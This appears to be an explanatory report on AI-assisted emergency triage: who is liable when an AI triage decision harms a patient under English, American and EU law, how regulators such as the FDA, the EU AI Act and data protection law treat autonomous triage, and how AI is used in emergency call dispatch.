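The last requirement is feedback, because a triage nurse often doesn't learn what happened to a patient after triage and so can't tell whether her overrides were wise. Hinson and Levin say that their tool produces outcome data that nursing leaders can use for training. Those data would be most useful if each nurse saw the results of her own decisions, including those where she accepted the tool's recommendation.

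One nurse will see too few critical patients to learn much from her own misses, so the hospital should also pool results across nurses. It could compare how often nurses were right when they chose a less urgent level than the software proposed and when they chose a more urgent one. If the downgrades were often wrong and the upgrades usually right, the hospital could require a second opinion before a nurse lowers a patient's urgency but let her raise it freely.

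## Who answers when an AI triage decision harms a patient?

When an AI triage decision harms a patient, the hospital is most likely to pay compensation, whether or not a nurse approved the decision. The nurse's approval mainly gives the family someone else to blame. How much the developer pays depends heavily on the country. Courts have decided few cases about AI in emergency medicine, as Amiot and Potier note in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine* (2025), so lawyers still rely largely on cases about other tools.

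Suppose a 61-year-old man walks into an emergency department with back pain and a numb leg. He has a torn aorta (aortic dissection), but software assigns him triage level 4, and he dies in the waiting room three hours later, before anyone has examined him. The software's decision could have reached him in two ways: a nurse saw the level on her screen and approved it, or it took effect without anyone's approval.

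### If a nurse approved the level

The family's most obvious claim is professional negligence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises a legal statement on how this might work in England by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice. The family must show that the nurse owed the man a duty of care, that she fell below the required standard, that this caused his death, and that the harm was foreseeable.

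The nurse owes the patient a duty of care with or without AI, but the standard of care is harder to apply. The court would ask whether a reasonable body of triage nurses would have acted as she did, so assigning the wrong triage level is not enough to prove negligence. If competent nurses would have asked about the numb leg and she didn't, the software's recommendation is no excuse. If the patient had mentioned only a sore back and looked well, the nurse may have done nothing wrong.

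The taskforce also thinks that a professional could sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI. A nurse could therefore face criticism for following the software or for ignoring it, depending on what her colleagues would have done.

Causation may be the family's biggest obstacle. In England, they must show that proper care would more likely than not have saved him. If prompt surgery would have given him a 40% chance of survival, the claim for his death would normally fail, however careless the nurse was. If the chance were 60%, it could succeed in full.

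The nurse would rarely pay the damages herself, because an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence. She could still face disciplinary action or lose her licence. The hospital also has its own duty to keep patients safe, which it could breach by giving her too little time for each patient or by buying software it never tested.

According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce says the NHS trusts that run English hospitals could be liable for a fault in an outside company's diagnostic tool, even if they had taken all reasonable precautions. A trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The same reasoning would probably apply to triage software.

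The family could also sue the developer for negligence. The maker of a specialised tool may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for clinicians to detect. A missed dissection could fit that description. The developer of a general-purpose language model underlying the tool is less likely to owe such a duty, because people can use the model for almost anything. A triage company that builds on that model may therefore have to bear the loss itself.

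### If nobody approved it

If no nurse had approved the triage decision, the family would focus on the hospital's decision to let the software act alone. The taskforce thinks that using AI without a human in the loop is likely to be negligent. In England today, autonomous triage could therefore look like a breach of duty before anyone examined how well the software worked.

That prediction is based on current practice, and the standard of care changes with practice. If good trials showed that the software missed fewer critical patients when it worked alone than when nurses approved its triage levels, a hospital could argue that removing nurse approval was reasonable. The hospital would still have to explain why nobody checked on the man again for three hours.

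In Italy, the hospital's managers might also face criminal liability. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that makes it an offence to omit mandatory human oversight from a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life. The offence applies only where the law requires oversight, so it does not make every autonomous decision a crime.

### What American emergency law requires

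An American family could also bring a malpractice claim, and it might sue the hospital under the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA), which Congress passed in 1986 to stop hospitals turning away emergency patients who could not pay. *Errors at triage don’t get off on the wrong foot* describes malpractice and EMTALA claims as the two usual kinds of lawsuit over triage.

*Special responsibilities of Medicare hospitals in emergency cases*, a regulation published in the eCFR, requires hospitals to give a medical screening examination to anyone who comes to the emergency department and asks for care, to determine whether they have an emergency medical condition. If they do, the hospital must stabilise them or arrange a proper transfer. The examination must be conducted by "individual(s)" whom the hospital's bylaws or rules designate as qualified. A hospital that breaks these rules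 can lose its agreement to treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

Triage alone does not normally meet this requirement. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, tells its inspectors that screening "begins, but typically does not end, with triage". Triage determines how soon a patient gets the examination that establishes whether there is an emergency. The man with the dissection had been triaged but not examined.

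According to Relias Media's *EMTALA Q&A*, even a triage nurse cannot complete the medical screening exam that EMTALA requires unless the hospital's rules name triage nurses as qualified. Under older federal guidance, reproduced in *Excerpts from Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act (EMTALA) manual*, officials need not accept the hospital's choice.

On a plain reading, the word "individual" prevents a hospital from appointing software as its examiner. The hospital also could not let software send the man home or redirect him to a clinic because his pain seemed minor. But the regulation does not expressly require a person to approve a triage level. Software that only orders the queue might therefore be lawful under EMTALA, as long as a qualified person later examines everyone in it. This is uncertain because CMS defines triage as a "clinical assessment", which an inspector could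 take to mean an assessment by a clinician.

The wrong triage level would not prove a violation. CMS says that a misdiagnosis does not breach the screening requirement if the hospital used all its resources, and that inspectors should not judge the screening by the patient's outcome. The unattended wait is more serious for the hospital, because its records must show that staff kept monitoring the man according to his needs.

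Hospitals must also screen patients with the same symptoms in the same way, whatever their race or ability to pay. Software could help a hospital show that it followed the same procedure for everyone. But if background facts such as insurance status changed the software's triage levels, as happened in tests by Aljohani and colleagues, the software could also produce evidence against the hospital.

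### When the software is a defective product

Under strict product liability, the family must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules, which were written with physical goods in mind, and expressly covers software. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes cloud services, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

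The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left out products launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December". Software launched earlier stays under the old rules, so the old and new rules will both apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

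Many countries were slow to prepare. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. The count missed Germany, which published its new law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so in a country without such a law, the man's family might have to rely on the old rules against the developer.

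Proving a defect could still be difficult. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Suppose the developer had told the hospital that its software misses 15% of critical patients, and tests confirmed that figure. The man's death would not show that the software had performed worse than promised, so the court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect a lower miss rate.

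Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, which helps the family. The developer also benefits, because the existence of a better product is not enough to make the software defective.

Outsiders usually can't see how the software reached its answer. The directive therefore lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and decision logs, once the family has shown that its claim is plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also presume some of what the family would otherwise have to prove.

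| What the family establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose the evidence required | The software was defective |
| The software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The software was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the death | The software was defective |
| The software was defective, and such a death is typical of the defect | The defect caused the death |
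| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The fourth would help the man's family most, because a defect that made triage software overlook dissections would be expected to cause deaths from delayed treatment. The developer would then have to show that the man would probably have died anyway. According to DataGuidance, the last presumption does not require the family to explain how the AI works. Germany has gone beyond the directive by letting courts order disclosure of evidence from third parties, which could include a hospital that holds the triage records.

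A nurse's approval of the triage level doesn't reduce what the developer owes the family. If a defect and another party's mistake both contributed to the death, the developer remains fully liable to the family, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. The developer's contract with the hospital can't remove the family's rights.

A hospital can also become the manufacturer. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so it could cover a hospital that trains its own triage model. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service can also count as its manufacturer. Suppose a hospital buys software designed to advise nurses, then turns off the step that requires their approval. The developer could argue that the hospital changed the product's purpose in a way the developer's risk assessment had not foreseen.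 The directive does not settle whether changing a setting counts as a substantial modification.

These rules do not cover claims that a hospital was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while a leading centre-right member says the existing AI rules are enough.

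In Britain, strict liability generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Software built into a check-in kiosk might be covered, but the same software running on a remote server probably would not be. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to include software and AI systems, but the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

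### How jurors react to AI advice

In one experiment, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia and colleagues tested how a physician's response to AI advice affects blame. They described invented cases in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for standard or nonstandard treatment, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated whether most physicians, and a reasonable physician, could have made the same decision (Medical Xpress, 2021).

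Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that participants judged physicians who accepted standard advice more favourably than those who rejected it. But physicians gained no protection by rejecting nonstandard advice and giving standard care.

If the same is true of triage, a nurse is safest agreeing with the software whenever its level looks normal. If it had unexpectedly proposed level 2 for the man with back pain, and she had lowered him to the level 4 that most nurses would choose, following ordinary practice might not have protected her. Jurors who think this way give nurses a reason not to correct the software, even though nurses are asked for their approval mainly so that they can correct it.

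A study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 suggests that the order of work matters too. According to Penn State, researchers gave mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, with the AI's help, than when the radiologist had read it once, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

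A triage nurse could do something similar by choosing a level before seeing the software's recommendation, then reconsidering afterward. This might protect her in court, but it may not make patients safer. The radiologist who read the scan twice got more sympathy from jurors but still missed the bleed.

Both experiments were about physicians, and neither tested a decision that software made alone, so they give no direct evidence of how jurors would treat a hospital that had stopped requiring a nurse's approval.

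### Does a responsibility gap require a human?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control it. When a machine learns its own rules, its makers and users may be unable to do either. In the dissection case, no engineer wrote a rule that put back pain and a numb leg at level 4.

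The responsibility gap is smaller than it seems. Nobody could have predicted this particular death, but the developer could measure how often its software missed critical patients. The hospital chose to use the software, accepted a cut-off and decided how often staff would reassess people in the waiting room. Managers can answer for those decisions just as they answer for employing too few nurses, even though they can't know which patient will be harmed.

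Adding a nurse fills the gap only if she can recognise the error and has time to correct it. Otherwise she becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over.

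In 2024, Tom Lawton and colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", held legally liable for AI systems they have little control over. The EU directive reduces this risk by keeping the developer liable to the family even when a nurse also made a mistake, but it doesn't protect her from a negligence claim or action by her employer.

*Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (Bignami, Berdini and Bellini, 2026) discusses the opposite worry, that responsibility for an automated triage error could be spread so widely among clinician, hospital and developer that nobody clearly answers for it. It describes a proposal to leave the final decision with clinicians. The family would then have a person to hold responsible, but that person would be no better at spotting a dissection.

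The crumple zone and the liability sink are therefore arguments against having a nurse approve decisions in name only. They support keeping a nurse only where she has a real chance to prevent harm, and otherwise making the hospital and developer answer for the system. Human supervision doesn't avoid the problem, because a nurse watching forty patients on a board would still be the nearest person to blame when the man died.

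One remaining reason to keep a person involved is that the family may want someone to explain what happened and apologise, which an insurer's payment can't replace. A named physician in charge of the triage system could do this without approving every patient's triage level.

### Making the developer pay

Under a policy adopted in 2019, the American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, and that they must accept that liability and carry suitable insurance. The association represents physicians, who would benefit from this arrangement, but its argument has merit because a developer can correct a fault in every hospital, while a nurse can correct only one patient's triage level. A few companies whose software already makes medical decisions on its own have accepted liability for those decisions.

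Developer liability could also distort triage by rewarding caution. Suppose one missed critical patient in 15 leads to a $1 million payout. In the earlier example of 10,000 arrivals, the standard setting missed 45 critical patients and the cautious setting missed 15, so the developer would pay $3 million at the standard setting and $1 million at the cautious one. The hospital would have to handle the cautious setting's 1,940 additional needless escalations. Patients delayed by those escalations would rarely know it, so few would sue.

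A contract could reduce this problem by letting the hospital choose the cut-off and making the developer responsible for the software's performance at that cut-off. The hospital would remain responsible for staffing and for checking on waiting patients. The contract could divide the cost between the hospital and the developer, but it could not limit the family's rights under the EU directive.

Insurers would have to decide whether they can cover these risks. AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a German trade report for insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law may leave businesses with gaps in their cover and urges brokers to check existing policies. The warning is about businesses in general, not medical AI. Italy's new decree lets people harmed by an AI system sue the liability insurer.

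Triage software also poses a problem for insurers because a single fault in a widely used product could produce claims from every hospital that installed it, all at the same time. Nurses' mistakes produce scattered claims, and an insurer can estimate roughly how many to expect each year. To set a premium for the software, an insurer would need to know how often it misses critical patients when it works alone and how many hospitals use the same version.

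## What do regulators allow and require?

Neither US medical device law nor the European Union's AI Act bans software from triaging patients on its own. US law requires developers to show that the software is safe and effective before they sell it, and the AI Act requires that a person be able to step in while it runs. European data protection law comes closest to a ban because it forbids most purely automated decisions based on health data.

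A ban makes autonomous triage unlawful however accurate the software is. A duty of oversight lets the software act first, as long as someone can understand, override and stop it. An approval requirement allows any degree of autonomy in principle, but the developer must pay for the evidence, and software that acts alone usually needs more evidence.

### When triage software is a medical device in the United States

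The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. To be exempt, software must meet all four conditions in the table.

| To escape regulation, the software must | At the triage desk |
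|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | A single blood pressure reading is fine, but an ECG tracing or hourly oxygen readings are not |
| Work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | The nurse's notes and the patient's history qualify |
| Support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it | A registered nurse is a health professional, but a patient at a kiosk is not |
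| Let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software | The nurse needs both the reasons and the time to weigh them |

Autonomous triage fails the last two conditions because no professional makes the judgment or reviews the reasons. It is therefore a device, which the developer can legally sell only with the FDA's permission.

Software that only advises a nurse can also fail the fourth condition. The FDA does not accept that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task" meets it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

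The agency's examples show that its treatment of software depends heavily on urgency. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the rules apply. Software may likewise suggest a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but software that does so for patients with acute back pain in an emergency, such as the man with the torn aorta, is a device.

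The example closest to triage is an algorithm that uses a radiologist's findings and other medical information to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. The FDA calls it a device because its output is specific and time-critical, even though a clinician supplied the information. By the same reasoning, software that recommends an ESI level is probably a device even if a nurse approves every level. A company could dispute this by arguing that a nurse with five minutes per patient has time to review the recommendation, and the FDA's guidance is not legally binding.

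### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The main concession is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

This change is relevant to triage software, which normally proposes one level, but the software must still meet the fourth condition, and the FDA still thinks that time-critical software cannot. According to the National Law Review, the agency also stopped treating urgency as a reason to fail the third condition, which makes little difference for the same reason. The law firm Cooley calls the changes incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and their effect on emergency triage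 may be even smaller.

The FDA's position could change again. In January 2025 it rejected a petition against the 2022 guidance and defended its stricter reading. A year later it relaxed parts of that reading without asking for public comment.

In less urgent care, software that keeps a clinician in charge can be exempt from FDA review. Emergency triage software probably does not qualify even with a nurse in charge, so the exemption gives developers little reason to keep the nurse. The nurse's presence can still reduce the evidence the FDA expects.

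### Software that moves a scan up the queue

The FDA has created a category for one kind of triage software, which analyses medical scans as they arrive and alerts a specialist if it finds signs of an emergency. Radiologists often have a long list of scans to read, and a patient with bleeding in the brain may be far down it.

The agency first allowed such a product on 13 February 2018, and FDA (2020) wrote the category into federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080. These products are class II (moderate risk), and most can reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

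Software in this category provides only "triage and notification" from its analysis, according to the FDA's product entry. The regulation prohibits it from removing a scan from the radiologist's queue or marking a suspicious spot on the image, and every scan still gets the usual reading by default. The developer must test how accurate the software is and whether it gets urgent scans read sooner. The required tests also include separate results by disease stage and type of scanner, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*.

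Nobody approves an alert before the software sends it, so in a narrow sense this is autonomous triage. This use is much safer than letting software assign every acuity level, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. If the software misses a bleed, the radiologist reads the scan later than if it had been flagged.

The equivalent in an emergency department would be software that can raise an alarm about a patient while a nurse triages everyone as usual. The radiology rules are not a precedent for software that assigns a patient to level 4 without anyone checking.

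### How the FDA may judge software that acts alone

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as large language models. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no policy but shows how the agency thinks about autonomy.

In its discussion paper, the FDA assesses risk on two scales, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One runs from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that assigns triage levels on its own would rank near the top of both.

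*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes how the FDA ranks example uses by risk. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would also count needless escalation as harm, so software couldn't pass simply by sending everyone to hospital.

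The possible evidence ranges from tests on past cases, through silent trials in which staff don't see the software's output, to prospective studies. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this change, but it has campaigned for it since 2024 and advises companies that would save money from it.

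For triage, the proposal would let hospitals that already use the software quickly collect the 100,000 or so arrivals needed to show a miss rate below 0.1%. But their patients would be exposed to the software's errors while the developer was still measuring the error rate. A large silent trial could measure the same misses without that exposure, although it could not show how staff behave once the software's triage levels take effect.

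Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk requires or how the levels relate to the FDA's existing device classes. Developers therefore can't yet tell how much evidence they would need for an autonomous system. Comments were due by 19 October 2026, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

Generative AI has few regulatory precedents. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says UpDoc talks with the patient but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision, so it is far from autonomous triage.

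FDA authorisation would also leave other federal duties in place, including EMTALA's requirement that a qualified person examine every emergency patient.

### State laws that keep people at the desk

States license health professionals and regulate hospitals, so they can require human involvement where the FDA does not. California's nurse staffing rules (Title 22, section 70217), for example, require every emergency department to assign triage to a registered nurse, who must be immediately available when patients arrive. The rules were written to guarantee staffing and don't mention AI or expressly stop software from proposing or even setting a triage level. They do stop a hospital from removing the triage nurse to save money.

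Newer state laws protect professional titles. Oregon bars AI from using titles such as "registered nurse", and California bars AI products from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care. A hospital in either state would have to be careful about calling its triage kiosk a nurse, but these laws would not affect the triage levels the kiosk assigns.

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, lets health practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes only if they review the records it creates. This requirement probably doesn't cover triage, because triage scales assign an acuity level rather than a diagnosis.

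Some laws that reserve medical decisions for people do not apply to how a hospital decides which emergency patients to see first. California's Senate Bill 1120, for example, requires a physician or another qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary when a health insurer might refuse to pay for it.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priority, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (Annex III, point 5(d)). The European Emergency Number Association states in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* that these systems "will not be banned".

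A system usually stays on the high-risk list even when a person is in charge. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that analyzes an emergency call and helps the call-taker judge how serious it is, which the Commission considers high-risk even though the call-taker decides. Software that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords is outside point 5(d) because it does not evaluate or classify the call.

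The Commission takes the same approach to job applications. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software that ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can overrule the ranking. A developer of triage software therefore can't avoid the AI Act's duties just by requiring a nurse's approval, and it gains little under this part of the law by doing so.

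The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs and adequate accuracy. The EU has postponed the original August 2026 deadlines for the systems listed in Annex III. RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a software vendor's blog post, describes the new date for emergency dispatch. The table shows how the amended dates apply.

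| System | Who checks that it complies | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that classifies emergency calls or sets dispatch priority | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that orders an emergency department's queue without a clinical assessment | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage software that is a medical device and needs outside certification | A certification body | 2 August 2028 |

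The Commission's example of emergency department triage covers only systems that prioritise patients without clinical assessment or diagnosis. Software probably cannot rank patients by urgency without assessing them, so few serious triage tools are likely to fit the example. Annex III itself has no such limit, so a triage device might fall under both headings, and a cautious developer would prepare for the earlier date.

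### Oversight without approval

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

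None of this, and nothing else in Article 14, requires a nurse to approve each triage level before it takes effect. The drafters knew how to impose such a rule, because the article contains one for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

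The AI Act therefore permits human supervision but not full autonomy. It is less clear whether one nurse can effectively oversee forty patients. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risks and the system's degree of autonomy, so a regulator could object if the nurse could stop the system but had no realistic chance of noticing when a patient needed her to intervene.

National law can be stricter. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis and treatment but always leaves the decision to medical professionals. This comes close to banning autonomous clinical decisions. It is less clear whether the law covers triage, which only determines the order in which clinicians see patients.

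### The medical device rules

Triage software with a medical purpose also needs approval under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause someone's health to deteriorate seriously, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent certification body must review software in all three classes.

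A patient in septic shock can die if software wrongly puts her at level 4, so a strict reading of the rule would place triage software in class III, the highest. A developer might argue for a lower class because clinicians make the diagnosis later. Either way, the class depends on the harm an error could cause, not on whether a nurse approves the level. Removing the nurse might leave the class unchanged, but the certification body would have good reason to ask for stronger evidence, since nobody would catch an error before it took effect.

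### When data protection law requires a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities cite decisions about access to health services as an example of decisions with significant effects. A triage level that makes a sick patient wait for hours would probably qualify, though a ten-minute change in the queue might not.

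The exceptions are narrow for health data. A hospital needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects patients' rights. Consent works badly in an emergency because an unconscious patient can't give it and a patient in severe pain may not feel free to refuse. The hospital would also need a nurse to triage everyone who refused.

Article 22 therefore works as a ban that national or EU lawmakers can lift for triage. It is also stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act. If software assigns a patient to level 4 and the nurse watching the board never considers him, her ability to intervene may satisfy the AI Act, but the decision is still likely to be solely automated. A hospital would have to comply with both laws.

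A nurse's routine approval may not exempt an AI triage system from Article 22. Data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, assigning a triage level could be an automated decision if nurses almost always accept it.

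### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI with a medical purpose under its existing device rules, which do not require a clinician to approve every output. In Britain, much medical software has been in the lowest-risk class, which allows manufacturers to declare their own products compliant. The MHRA has planned for years to move more of this software into classes that need independent review. That would raise the cost of triage software whether or not it acts alone.

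In September 2025 the agency set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules, with recommendations planned for 2026. In its call for evidence, the commission asked whether the present rules are adequate, how to keep checking AI once it is in use, and how to divide responsibility between developers, healthcare organisations and clinicians. The last question matters most for autonomous triage, because no nurse approves the decision and someone else must therefore be responsible for it.

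In England, NHS safety standards already require a hospital that introduces health software to name a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees the assessment of the software's risks. The officer is responsible for the system as a whole but doesn't have to see individual patients' triage levels.

British data protection law is a bigger obstacle. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general rules on automated decisions but kept tight limits on significant decisions that use health data. These need meaningful human involvement unless the patient explicitly consents, or the law requires or authorises the decision and it serves a substantial public interest. An NHS hospital that wanted software to set triage levels alone would therefore have to meet one of these conditions, even if the software was accurate and the MHRA's rules allowed it.

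## What has AI changed in emergency calls and ambulances?

AI has barely changed who makes decisions in emergency call centres and ambulances. Some call centres and researchers have used software to detect cardiac arrests or rank waiting patients, but a person still decides where to send the ambulance. The main exception is the non-emergency phone line, where some American cities let a voice agent handle calls on its own.

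### From a caller's words to a priority

Call-takers follow rules more closely than triage nurses do, partly because many of them have no clinical training. In South West England they read from the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a script that ambulance services use in many countries. According to *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls*, they first ask whether the patient is breathing, is awake and has noisy breathing. The script then branches by complaint and ends in a code, and each ambulance service decides how to respond to each code.

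Swedish emergency call operators need six months' training but no medical education. They look up the complaint in an index of just over 30 chapters and choose a priority from 1 to 3, according to *The potential of new prediction models for emergency medical dispatch prioritisation*. They can also advise the caller to travel without an ambulance or contact a clinic.

The phone protocol that Dutch out-of-hours doctors' services use for chest pain is even more mechanical. An assistant checks for signs of poor circulation, then asks seven questions in a fixed order. The answers produce an urgency code from U1 to U5, and U1 and U2 both mean care within an hour. The assistant can depart from the code after consulting a doctor, according to *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*.

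Call-takers therefore already follow written rules for much of what a nurse decides by judgment at the hospital door. Those interviewed for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* liked following rules, and one said it gave callers the same service whoever picked up the phone.

The script can't turn a frightened person's words into an answer. A man whose heart has stopped may still gasp, and his wife may say that he is breathing. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* reports that callers described breathing in so many ways that new categories had to be added as the recordings were reviewed. In England the script may not return to the breathing question once the caller has answered it, so a wrong answer at the start can affect the rest of the call.

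### What the phone leaves out

Even with a script, dispatchers often get the priority wrong. In *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, 53 Swedish operators handled simulated calls for which experts had agreed on the right priority. The operators chose that priority in 54% of calls with the usual three-level protocol and 48% with a new four-level one. Results look better for real calls when researchers compare the dispatcher's priority with the crew's assessment on arrival. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* cites undertriage rates of 4.8% in Sweden and 4.6% in Switzerland by that measure.

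Some overtriage by phone isn't a mistake. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* that some patients are rightly rated as at risk during the call and prove stable only when a crew examines them. Scott's team belongs to the organisation responsible for MPDS, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point is sound because a call-taker can't take a pulse.

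Adding a clinician to the call doesn't obviously help identify the patient's condition. In a Swedish study, *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, the condition recorded at dispatch matched the ambulance crew's assessment in 66.4% of calls that an operator handled alone and 62.2% of those in which a nurse helped. Nurses joined only about one call in twenty, probably the harder ones, so the study doesn't show that their help reduced accuracy.

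Software has the same limits, and it must also make out what the caller said. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. One speech recognition system had a word error rate of 42%, or about four errors for every ten words spoken. Another reached 16% on simulated French calls, but only after training on similar calls.

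Dispatch mistakes are also harder to undo than mistakes in a hospital. A triage nurse who realises that a man at level 4 is seriously ill can walk him to a treatment room, but a dispatcher in the same position may find that the nearest ambulance left ten minutes ago for someone else. Diverting it wastes the time already driven and makes the other patient wait longer. Once the caller has hung up, the dispatcher may never learn that the patient has got worse.

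### The Copenhagen alerts

Recognising cardiac arrest is an obvious use for AI in a call centre, because a caller who knows what is happening can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised in the first call.

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers in Copenhagen recognize cardiac arrests between September 2018 and December 2019. The software transcribed each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, the system randomly showed or withheld a warning. Dispatchers who saw the warning could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a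 vehicle with a physician.

The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the warnings and 90.5% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

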